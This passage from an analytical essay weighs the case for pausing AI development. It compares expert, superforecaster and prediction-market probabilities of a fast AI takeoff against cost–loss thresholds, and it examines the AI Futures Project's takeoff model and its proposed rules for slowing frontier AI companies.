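Economic growth also counts against delay. If rapid AI progress raises growth from 2% to 5%, starting a year later leaves advanced economies about 3% poorer in every later year than they would be without the delay. Economists in the survey by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues forecast American growth in the late 2040s of 3.5% with rapid progress and 2.5% without assuming any scenario, which would make the loss about 1% in every later year. This loss would fall on people much richer than people today, for whom an extra dollar matters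 less.

Some harms of rapid progress are missing too. The median expert in Wave 9 gave a roughly 25% chance that two more of the largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if progress were rapid. Losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI would be about $70 billion in 2031 with rapid progress and $46 billion with slow progress. The cybercrime losses are small compared with the other quantities, but a lasting loss of democracy in two large countries might not be, and there is no agreed way to express it in lives.

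### Why the gap between scenarios is not the effect of a pause

A forecast that assumes some condition does not necessarily show what that condition would cause, because worlds that meet the condition also differ in other ways. For example, orchards are colder on nights when growers light their heaters, but heaters do not cause frost. Astral Codex Ten treats this as a known flaw of conditional forecasts, since the people who use them usually want to know what an action would cause. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues likewise caution that worlds with rapid AI progress probably differ from slow ones in more than AI's capabilities.

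AI may progress rapidly because companies are racing one another or because governments have chosen not to regulate. Either would make a catastrophe more likely at any given level of capability, and a one-year pause might leave both unchanged. In that case, a pause would not remove the part of the 8-point gap that they cause. The gaps in disease deaths and life expectancy may also be partly due to other causes, since rapid progress may be more likely in worlds that are already peaceful and prosperous.

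A pause would also delay the rapid scenario by about a year, or less if developers caught up afterwards, rather than turn it into the slow one. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant at the end of 2030, and it may take decades to become much more.

The gap still gives a very rough estimate of how much a year of delay would help. In Wave 8, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, if it came this century. Suppose that AGI arrives about twenty years later under slow progress than under rapid progress, that this delay explains the entire 8-point gap, and that each year contributes equally. One year of delay would then remove 0.4 points, or 5% of the gap. That is more than the 1.8% required when only the three diseases count, but far less than the 39% required when everyone gains ten years of life. The estimate is too high if racing or lax regulation explains part of the gap,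 and too low if the first year of extra preparation helps more than the twentieth.

Asking forecasters directly about a pause would avoid some of these conversions. The institute has begun to collect AI models' forecasts of risk under different policies, but such conditional forecasts are biased in their own way. Governments are more likely to impose a pause after something has gone badly wrong, so scenarios with a pause could look more dangerous than those without one even if every pause reduced risk.

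## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and forecasters' track record

Nobody can check the LEAP panel's forecasts for 2030 yet, but an earlier project by the same institute has begun to show how accurate such forecasters are. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought 89 superforecasters and 80 experts together for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had been resolved. Four of these concerned advances in AI, all of which happened. The superforecasters had given these advances an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

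Tripling the superforecasters' odds would make them equal to the experts' odds on those four questions. The same correction would raise their probability of AGI by 2030 from 1% to 3%, crossing the 2.5% threshold, one of the four reference thresholds for a pause (0.5%, 2.5%, 5% and 25%).

### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Participants forecast alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and then in mixed teams. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the institute promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. For later dates it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will forecast, because nobody could be paid for correctly predicting extinction. The institute also rewarded good written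 arguments.

Four months of discussion changed few participants' views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants may have looked mainly for evidence that confirmed what they already believed. Those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

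In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, readers noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who worried about AI more than most, recalled meeting nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. In his account, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype.

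### The AI forecasts and the risk economists would accept

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports the median forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. A catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10% of people within five years, and extinction means a human population below 5,000. The last row comes from a follow-up survey that only some participants answered.

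| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

The LEAP experts' 5% for a catastrophe by 2100, given in 2026, lies between the two groups.

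The economists' ceilings on tolerable extinction risk are Growiec and Prettner's 0.28% and Jones's 1.9%, 4.9% and 35%, depending on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 exceeds only the lowest of these, and the experts' 3% exceeds the lowest two. But the ceilings apply to a world that has decided to build the AI, so forecasts that assume AGI are a better match. Of these, the superforecasters' 1% still exceeds only the lowest ceiling, and the experts' 6% exceeds all but the 35%.

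Participants with the highest reciprocal scores gave lower risk estimates. Among the top fifth, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts, both below every ceiling. This is weak evidence that the lower figures are right, because that group included only five experts and the superforecasters scored well mainly by predicting one another accurately.

The medians also barely reflect a few very high answers, which matter because the cost–loss rule uses the mean. In the comments on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, a member of the research team said that one superforecaster initially put extinction by 2030 at 21.9%. In a group of 88, that answer alone raises the initial mean to at least 0.25%, about 2,500 times the final median. For a stated probability of extinction, the threshold is c/(V × e), or 0.05% for a pause that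 costs 0.01 years of output. The median is far below this threshold, while the initial mean is at least five times the threshold. Much of the case for a pause based on these figures would therefore depend on one person, who may have answered carelessly or changed the figure later.

### How the near-term forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the institute's September 2025 study of the settled questions. The table shows the probability each group gave to the outcome that occurred. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU contains exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about long texts.

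| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, multiplying these ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 that the experts were the better guides to AI. But the same improvement in language models probably caused all four results, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, and the odds are closer to 3 to 1.

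Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, so they did not consistently underestimate technological change. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

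Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant, while educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant. Individual forecasters could not beat a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still did not beat the trend rule. The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities. They would be little help in forecasting a fast takeoff, because it would break the trend.

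Forecasters also underestimated AI progress in an earlier contest. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a series of benchmark forecasts that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected between 2021 and 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin. By the second year, machine learning researchers were better calibrated, but superforecasters' estimates were still too low.

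### Forecasts since 2025

LEAP has produced similar errors. In Wave 4, at the end of 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

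The miss looks smaller when counted in problems. The set had only 15, according to a comment under the institute's post. GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added two to the problems that some AI system could already solve.

The Wave 8 forecasts of task length may also prove too low. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and METR's estimate for Mythos was already close to that in May. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April, and superforecasters expected 3.5 hours by December. Experts expected 8-hour tasks by 2030 and superforecasters by 2028. The experts' medians imply that task length would double about every seven months until the end of 2026, then only every two and a half to three years. Superforecasters, who were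 the more sceptical group in 2022, now expected faster progress than experts did.

People who expected rapid progress have predicted benchmark scores more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines predictions by 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were almost exactly right on METR's RE-Bench (1.1, against an actual 1.13) and on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40%, against 40.7%). They were too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test (62%, against 82%), and too high on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified (88%, against 80.9%).

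Their forecasts of effects outside the benchmarks were worse. They predicted that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would be $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did.

### When an error changes the decision

A miscalibrated forecast leads to a wrong decision only if the stated probability and the correct one lie on opposite sides of the threshold. The reference threshold is 2.5%, because a pause costs 0.05 years of world output and averts a loss of 2 years of output if a takeoff is coming.

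| Stated probability | Correct probability | Decision on the stated figure | Cost of the error, in years of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | No pause | 0 |
| 1% | 4% | No pause | 0.03 |
| 4% | 1% | Pause | 0.03 |
| 10% | 40% | Pause | 0 |

The 30-point error in the last row causes no loss because a pause is worthwhile at either figure. The 3-point errors each lose about eleven days of world output. For example, when the correct figure is 4%, a pause would have averted an expected loss of 0.08 years of output while giving up 0.05 years.

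Someone who pauses when there was no chance of a takeoff loses 0.05, while someone who fails to pause before a certain takeoff loses 1.95. If the catastrophe were a tenth as large, the losses would be 0.05 and 0.15. Underestimating the probability of a takeoff is therefore the more dangerous mistake when the threshold is low, and forecasters' errors on AI benchmarks have mostly been underestimates.

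In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. A fast takeoff by then would almost certainly involve AGI, so 1% is roughly the most the superforecasters could have given a takeoff. Tripling the odds raises that to about 3%, which is above the 2.5% threshold but below the 5% one.

However, the reference thresholds assume a 10% chance that a takeoff ends in catastrophe (q), while the superforecasters gave a 1% chance of extinction even if AGI arrives by 2070. With q at 1% and extinction valued at 100 years of output, the threshold is 5% for a pause that costs 0.01 and 25% for one that costs 0.05, both above the corrected 3%. The superforecasters also gave a 3% chance of extinction by 2200. Using that as q lowers the thresholds to 1.7% and 8.3%, so the corrected 3% would justify the pause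 that costs 0.01.

The experts' 6% estimate gives thresholds for pausing of 0.8% and 4.2%. Their 9% probability of AGI is above both without any correction, although their probability of a fast takeoff could be lower. The AI questions that have been settled are about capabilities, which are relevant to the probability of a takeoff, but nobody has been able to score a forecast of q.

### Whether benchmark errors carry over to takeoff

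Forecasters may also be underestimating the probability of takeoff, because their doubts about it had the same source as their doubts about AI progress. In the tournament's written arguments, those who expected advanced AI to arrive late suggested that making models larger might stop producing progress and that new breakthroughs would be necessary. The benchmark results count against that view, so anyone who relied on it should now expect both AGI and a takeoff sooner.

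Superforecasters have raised their estimates a great deal. In the 2022 follow-up survey, they put AGI by 2070 at 13%. In Wave 8 of LEAP, they gave the same 80% chance of AGI before 2100 as the experts, with a median date of 2047, which implies about a 40% chance by that year. The Wave 8 definition, which left out physical work, was easier to meet, and the respondents were not all the same people. But the change is large enough that applying the full 2022 correction to a 2026 forecast would probably double-count some of the evidence.

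Forecasters' errors on benchmarks may not carry over to their takeoff forecasts, because benchmarks may measure the wrong thing. Astral Codex Ten points out that superforecasters and experts gave almost the same forecasts for AI benchmarks in 2030, yet differed roughly eightfold on extinction. Much of their dispute may therefore be about whether high scores reflect general intelligence or optimisation for narrow tasks. A forecaster who holds the second view can be wrong about every benchmark and have no reason to change their takeoff forecast.

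Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) describes forecasters who reason this way. ForecastBench compares how accurately AI systems and superforecasters make forecasts. The median superforecaster expected AI to pass the human score by 2028, earlier than experts (2030) or the public (2033). But many forecasters thought this would prove little, because the human score dates from 2024, many questions cover data-rich subjects such as weather and sport, and with enough AI entries one may succeed by chance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in this reading, but the objections are reasonable. Epoch AI has a similar worry about RE-Bench, whose tidy tasks with quick feedback are unlike real AI research.

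The accuracy records do not favour either side of the dispute about risk. In the tournament, the correlations between short-run accuracy and long-run forecasts of risk were all close to zero. In Epoch AI's analysis, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later. The error on revenue is harder for the sceptics to explain, because customers were paying for AI's usefulness rather than its test scores. But revenue can grow quickly without AI speeding up its own development.

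Someone who is unsure whether the superforecasters' errors about benchmarks carry over to takeoff can apply part of the correction. Suppose that the superforecasters' odds should triple if the errors carry over and stay the same if they do not. A person who thinks the two equally likely should move from 1% to 2%, which is still below the 2.5% threshold. They would have to be 75% sure that the errors carry over to cross the threshold.

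## Metaculus and prediction markets

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, a public website, or bet in a prediction market, whereas tournaments and panels recruit their forecasters. On these platforms, most probabilities of a fast takeoff in the next few years are between 8% and 35%, above at least three of the four reference thresholds (0.5%, 2.5%, 5% and 25%). These figures come from fairly small groups, and the way bets pay out also distorts market prices. Both kinds of forecast may already account for the possibility of a pause.

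### From weak AGI to superintelligence

The Metaculus question closest to a fast takeoff is *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, posted by the user casens (2021). It covers the time between the first weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI. On 26 October 2026, the median answer from 357 forecasters was 28.1 months. They put a quarter of the probability on less than 8.45 months and another quarter on more than 117 months, or nearly ten years.

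The forecast has changed little in a year. In October 2025, the median of 332 forecasters on Metaculus was 32.8 months. Over the same period, the median date for the first general AI, which has to meet a higher standard than weak AGI, moved from June 2033 to November 2030. Most of that shift came after June 2026, when the median was still February 2033. AI researchers' survey answers also changed much more on arrival dates than on what would follow.

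### A worked example

The distribution of answers gives a probability of a fast takeoff once "fast" has a time limit, such as two years. That limit lies between the lower quartile (8.45 months) and the median (28.1 months), so the probability is between 25% and 50%. The forecast is spread over a very wide range, so it makes sense to interpolate on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling of the length counts equally:

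25% + 25% × ln(24/8.45) / ln(28.1/8.45) = 25% + 25% × 0.87 = 47%

The same calculation gives 32% with a limit of one year. The October 2025 quartiles give 44% for two years, so the probability of a fast takeoff rose by about 3 percentage points in a year.

Like the AI Impacts answers, these probabilities assume that AGI arrives, so the table shows them multiplied by the chance that it arrives by a given date. The dates are the medians and quartiles of the October 2026 forecasts, made by about 1,800 people for weak AGI and 1,900 for general AI.

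| Arrival | Chance | Followed by superintelligence within one year | Within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI by September 2027 | 50% | 16% | 23% |
| Weak AGI by November 2029 | 75% | 24% | 35% |
| General AI by March 2028 | 25% | 8% | 12% |
| General AI by November 2030 | 50% | 16% | 23% |

Every figure is above 5%, but only one is above 25%. The figures for general AI are probably too low, because the gap to superintelligence should be shorter when the starting point is more capable. Multiplying also assumes that an early arrival doesn't change the chance of a fast takeoff.

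The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a much lower median probability, 10%. Using it instead of 47% would reduce the figures in the last column to between 2.5% and 7.5%.

### Manifold's takeoff markets

On Manifold, people bet with a play currency called mana. A share pays 1 mana if an event happens, so a price of 0.20 implies a probability of roughly 20%. Manifold's *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?* has the rule closest to a fast takeoff. It requires superintelligence to appear and directly cause major social, political or environmental disruption within six months of the first AGI. The disruption test is fairly easy to pass, since mass layoffs or solving a long-standing problem in mathematics could be enough.

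Manifold's *Will there be an intelligence explosion before 2035?* requires strong evidence that AGI has entered a rapid cycle of self-improvement that takes it far beyond human ability in most cognitive fields. The cycle need not have reached superintelligence by the deadline if it is clearly heading there.

| Event | Earlier price | Latest price | Traders | Thresholds exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
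| Fast take-off before 2030 | 42% (March 2025) | 20% (February 2026) | 20 | 3 |
| Intelligence explosion before 2035 | 59% (January 2025) | 78% (October 2025) | 15 | 4 |
| Software intelligence explosion before 2040 | | 66% (February 2026) | 7 | 4 |

The two longer markets cover takeoffs that a one-year pause in 2026 would hardly affect, so their probabilities should be compared with higher thresholds. The first condition of Manifold's *Software Intelligence Explosion by 2040?* is also easy to meet. It requires a five-year period in which better software improves efficiency at least a hundredfold. If algorithms keep improving about threefold a year, as they have recently, the five-year gain will be about 243-fold without an intelligence explosion.

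With so few traders, obvious mistakes can last. In March 2025, Manifold priced a fast take-off before 2030 at 42% and "After 2030 / Never" at 76%, a total of 118% for two outcomes that cannot both happen. A trader could have bet against both for 0.82 and been guaranteed at least 1 back. By February 2026 the total was down to 104%, so part of the fall in the pre-2030 price from 42% to 20% may have been a correction of this error and not a response to news about AI.

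### Explosive economic growth

Takeoff can also be defined by economic growth. According to AI Impacts, the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval (growth of about 19% a year) before it first doubles within a single year. In April 2025, 221 forecasters gave this outcome a 57% chance in Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018), and the figure was the same in October.

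The other 43% may include futures in which output never doubles that quickly, so it isn't the probability of a fast takeoff. *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (WilliamKiely, 2020) has a deadline of 2050. Its forecast in October 2025 was also 43%, from 92 people, up from 34% in December 2024. A one-year doubling would almost certainly count as a four-year doubling too, so 43% is an upper limit on the probability of a fast takeoff by 2050 under Christiano's definition. If the 57% applies to futures in which output does double, the chance of a fast takeoff by 2050 is 43% × 43%, or 18%. This is above three thresholds, but a one-year pause would not cover most of the 24 years.

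Forecasts of still faster growth contradict one another. In late 2025, 51 Metaculus forecasters gave about a 25% chance that world output would grow by 30% or more in at least one year this century. But in December 2024, 166 people forecasting on Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow by at least 30%* gave a 59% chance of such growth within 15 years of human-level AI. Both forecasts can be right only if human-level AI has at most a 42% chance (25/59) of arriving by about 2085, but most Metaculus forecasters expect general AI by 2030. The 44 traders in Manifold's *Will the world economy grow by more than 30% in a single year before 2035?* also put the chance at 25%, but for the next decade alone.

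Economic growth is an imperfect measure of takeoff. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* argues that AI could improve gradually but barely affect the economy until it was close to transforming it, so output would jump after a slow takeoff. A fast takeoff, on the other hand, might never show up as growth if it soon ended in catastrophe.

### Real-money markets

The real-money markets closest to the subject pay out on announcements. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, a Kalshi market also offered through the Solflare cryptocurrency wallet, pays if a company officially announces that it has achieved AGI, and phrases such as "AGI-like" do not count. In June 2026 the price was 71% for an announcement before 2030. In Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, the April prices for an announcement by OpenAI were 44% before 2030 and 15% before 2027. The before-2027 odds had barely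 moved since late 2025, when The Information reported prices of 11% to 15% on Kalshi and Polymarket for an OpenAI announcement the following year.

The market price of 71% exceeds all four thresholds, but a company could announce AGI for publicity, or keep quiet during a takeoff. Multiplying the price by the researchers' 10% for superintelligence within two years gives 7%, and using the Metaculus forecasters' 47% instead gives 33%. The price therefore does not show whether the probability of a fast takeoff exceeds 25%.

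### Bets that nobody can collect

Winning a bet is worthless to someone who dies in the event. Suppose that a fast takeoff has probability p, that a share of takeoffs q ends in catastrophe, and that money has no value afterwards. A trader who buys a share at price m gains 1 − m if a takeoff goes well and loses m if none happens. The trader breaks even when

p × (1 − q) × (1 − m) = (1 − p) × m

so p = m / (1 − q + m × q). With q at the reference value of 10%, a price of 20% corresponds to a probability of 22%, so the distortion is small. With q at 50%, it corresponds to 33%, which is above the highest threshold.

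The distortion is much greater when people bet on the catastrophe itself, because a winning share would be worthless however likely the catastrophe is. A commenter on *AI Doom Markets*, a forum post listing such markets, argues that they work as "mana-weighted polls". Metaculus has the same problem, though it awards points instead of money. In October 2026, 168 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 1% chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI. Forecasters can see their scores only if humans survive, so 0% is the best-scoring forecast whatever they believe.

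In October 2025, 104 people answered another question, listed beside casens's, about how the existential risk from AGI depends on when it arrives. They put the risk at 40% if AGI arrives between 2025 and 2029. Existential risk is broader than extinction and has no five-year limit, which explains some of the gap between the two estimates. The threshold depends heavily on which estimate is used for q. With V at 100 years of output, c at 0.01 and e at 20%, the threshold is 5% if q is 1% and about 0.1% if q is 40%.

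One way around the problem is to bet only on the takeoff, which most traders expect to survive, and to estimate q by other means. Another is for a skeptic to pay a worried person upfront, and for the worried person to repay the money with interest if no catastrophe happens. The worried person can then spend the money before any catastrophe.

### Money tied up for years

A trader who buys a share that pays out in 2030 can't use the money until then. The price of a share in a distant event can therefore stay wrong, because traders would earn too little by correcting it.

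In February 2026, the 20% market had almost four years to run. If traders can earn 5% a year elsewhere, a payment of 1 at the start of 2030 is worth about 0.83 to them. For a trader who gives the takeoff a probability of p, betting against it costs 0.80 and is worth (1 − p) × 0.83, which is profitable only if p is below 3%. Betting on it costs 0.20 and is worth p × 0.83, which is profitable only if p is above 24%. Traders whose p is between 3% and 24% therefore have no reason to move the price. A probability of 3% exceeds two of the thresholds, and 24% exceeds three.

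The distortion tends to raise the prices of unlikely events and lower those of likely ones. The 78% price for an intelligence explosion before 2035 is consistent with any belief above about 66%. Platforms could remove most of the distortion by paying interest on stakes. Metaculus forecasters stake no money, but they may have little reason to be careful when scoring is far off. casens's question is scheduled to settle on 1 January 2200.

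### Forecasts that already include a pause

The cost–loss rule requires a probability conditional on nobody pausing, but neither the Metaculus question on the length of a takeoff nor Manifold's fast take-off market includes that condition. Dividing their figures by 1 − r corrects for this, where r is the chance that a pause prevents a takeoff that would otherwise have happened.

| Chance that a pause prevents the takeoff (r) | Corrected probability for a published 4% | For a published 20% |
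|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.4% | 22% |
| 25% | 5.3% | 27% |
| 50% | 8% | 40% |
| 75% | 16% | 80% |

Adjusting for an r above 20% raises the published 4% above the 5% threshold and the published 20% above the 25% threshold. With an r of 25%, the Manifold market's range of 3% to 24% becomes about 4% to 32%. The low end of the adjusted range exceeds two of the four thresholds, and the high end exceeds all four.

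The overall chance of a pause is a poor value for r if governments are more likely to pause when a takeoff is near. Suppose that without a pause, a takeoff would happen in 40 of 100 possible futures, and that governments pause in half of those 40 and in none of the others. A takeoff then happens in 20 futures, so an accurate forecaster publishes 20%. The overall chance of a pause is also 20%, and using it as r gives a 25% chance of takeoff without a pause, instead of the correct 40%. The correct r is 50%, the chance of a pause in the futures where a takeoff would otherwise happen.

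Forecasters can instead make the assumption explicit. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast automated AI research "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, a forecast for the AI 2027 scenario, also assumes that neither governments nor companies slow development. A market could build in a similar assumption by cancelling all bets if a pause occurs.

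But a cancelled-bet market would not fix the error in the example above. Of the 80 futures without a pause, 20 have a takeoff, so the market price would again be 25%. The price would be wrong because the absence of a pause would be a sign that no takeoff was near. A better version would open just before a government decides whether to pause, and would cancel the bets only if it chose to pause. Traders would then know nearly as much as the officials, so the decision would reveal less about whether a takeoff was coming.

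## The AI Futures Project and AI company staff

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, publishes its probabilities of a takeoff and a limit on the risk it would let AI companies take. Its figures imply a pause threshold of about 0.14%, below all four reference thresholds (0.5%, 2.5%, 5% and 25%). The threshold is low because the group's worked example gives a full-speed takeoff a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. One member's forecasts put the chance of a fast takeoff starting in an average year at roughly 5% to 10%.

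Staff at AI companies also publish forecasts, and some of their probabilities are higher. But these mostly concern the automation of AI research, which might not lead to a takeoff.

### How the takeoff model works

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates software research at a leading AI company. In the simulation, AI first takes over coding. The group calls a system an Automated Coder once the company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI then gets better at choosing experiments and learning from them, which the group calls research taste, until the company no longer needs people for research. After that, AI improves itself, possibly until it reaches superintelligence, meaning that it is twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional at virtually all cognitive tasks.

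Automated coding lets a company run more experiments, but it soon runs short of computing power. After that, the pace depends on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. With the group's median settings, taste improves too slowly. If better taste alone were speeding up research, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last, so a 6-month doubling would be followed by one of 7.2 months. The doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations. Cunningham and colleagues also estimated that the feedback loop was not yet sustaining itself. The AI Futures model adds a growing supply of chips, which can make a takeoff fast even when the loop alone would fade.

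With the settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, the model gives a 26% chance of going from the Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year and 43% within three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60% because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design and manufacturing, and because he thought companies with plenty of AI labour would turn to research that needs less computing power.

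The group later added the time a company needs to retrain its models with new algorithms, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

### Forecasts for automated coding

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Lifland moved his median date for the Automated Coder from early 2032 to mid-2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the group, moved his from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group estimated the date by extrapolating three trends: the length of coding tasks AI can do, the revenue of the leading AI company, and coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. All three gave similar dates.

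The simplest version of the uplift method uses three numbers. Kokotajlo thinks uplift is now 2, the part above 1 doubles every five months, and the Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives spring 2028. If today's uplift were only 1.04, the lowest figure he considers plausible, the growth would take about 44 months, until spring 2030. If today's uplift is 2 but the doubling time is ten months, the date would also be delayed by nearly two years.

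The evidence for the doubling time is thin. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25 in one survey and 4 in another about seven months later, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later survey covered an unusually strong model, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again out of deference to colleagues. If staff exaggerate the gain by the same proportion each time, the doubling time is unaffected. But the first survey reported the median answer of 30 heavy users and the second a geometric mean, so part of the rise could come from the change of method.

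Kokotajlo also compares events with *AI 2027*. If progress continues at 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder arrives in mid-2027, and at 60% it arrives in early 2028. Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster, puts the chance of the Automated Coder arriving at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The model's figures were 70% and nearly 90%, which he thought overconfident.

The August forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, which is the no-pause assumption that the cost–loss rule needs. Lifland's April median was about four years away. If the chance were the same every year, it would be about 16% a year, because 0.84 to the fourth power is about 0.5. Multiplying that by his 30% and 60% gives a yearly chance of about 5% that a one-year takeoff begins and 10% that one of up to three years does. The chance might be below average in the first year or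 two, but takeoffs in the model tend to be faster when the Automated Coder arrives early, so multiplying may understate the near-term risk.

### Four ways to slow the frontier

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project also published *How to pace the US frontier*, which sets out four domestic rules that the US government could impose on AI companies.

| Measure | What companies would have to do | Main weakness |
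|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Use all their computing power to serve customers | They could stockpile data for later training |
| Compute floors | Give at least 70% to outside customers and 25% to published safety research | Most of the time gained comes early, when AI is less dangerous |
| Lag | Use only models at least nine months old for AI research | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
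| Risk cap | Keep existential risk below a limit, such as 1% a month | Assessors may be wrong, or companies may put pressure on them |

The group sees the pause as a stopgap until one of the other measures is ready. Compute floors would leave about 5% of computing power for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish their safety research because regulators would struggle to tell it apart from ordinary AI research. A company that used its safety allocation to improve its models would then be paying for results that its competitors got for free. The group would start the safety research floor at about 5% and raise it if it produced useful work.

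The lag would slow research most when models were improving fastest, so people who doubt that AI will speed up its own development should expect little loss from it. In the threshold formula, the lag's fixed cost c is low, and most of its total cost is the forgone benefit b, which the world loses only if a takeoff is coming. Its threshold would therefore be lower than that of a pause that averted the same risk at the same total cost.

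### What a cap of 1% a month allows

The risk cap limits a hazard rate, the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given month if it has not happened already. At a monthly hazard of 1%, the chance of getting through a month is 99%, and the chance of getting through a year is 0.99^12, or about 89%. The risk over a year is therefore about 11%, slightly less than 12%.

A single company at the cap would run a 16.5% risk over an 18-month takeoff. The cap applies to each company, so three companies would together run a 42% risk. The group derived the cap from its goal of lowering the risk of irreversible AI takeover from 75% to about 40%, roughly the total for three companies over 18 months. If the slowdown stretched the takeoff to 30 months and all three companies used their full allowance, the total would be about 60%.

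Even the 42% is above Jones's highest ceiling, 35%. A single company at the cap would reach Growiec and Prettner's ceiling of 0.28% in about nine days.

The group calls its own limit enormously high. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A hazard of 1% a month is about one in 73,000 per hour, roughly 14,000 times as high.

The cap is this high because the group asked what the United States could achieve alone without losing its lead to China. The economists' planner can choose not to build the AI, but in the group's example, China builds it if the United States does not. The group would tighten the cap if China adopted similar rules and relax it if China sped up.

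### The pause threshold from Gan's calibration

A pause threshold depends on the risk with and without a pause, but the project gives the risk only for a takeoff at full speed (75%) and for one under its risk cap (about 40%). Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff would also lower the risk to 40%. The project never claimed this, and it thinks a well-run cap would work better than a fixed restriction on computing power, so 40% may be too optimistic for a pause.

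The calibration also uses the project's judgments that a full-speed takeoff takes 18 months, that there are three frontier companies, and that the United States can tolerate a delay of about a year. Gan chose the rest of the inputs, assuming that half of the hazard comes from operating the current model and half from advancing to a stronger one, that three quarters of the hazard comes in the upper half of the capability range, and that safety knowledge reduces every later hazard by the same proportion.

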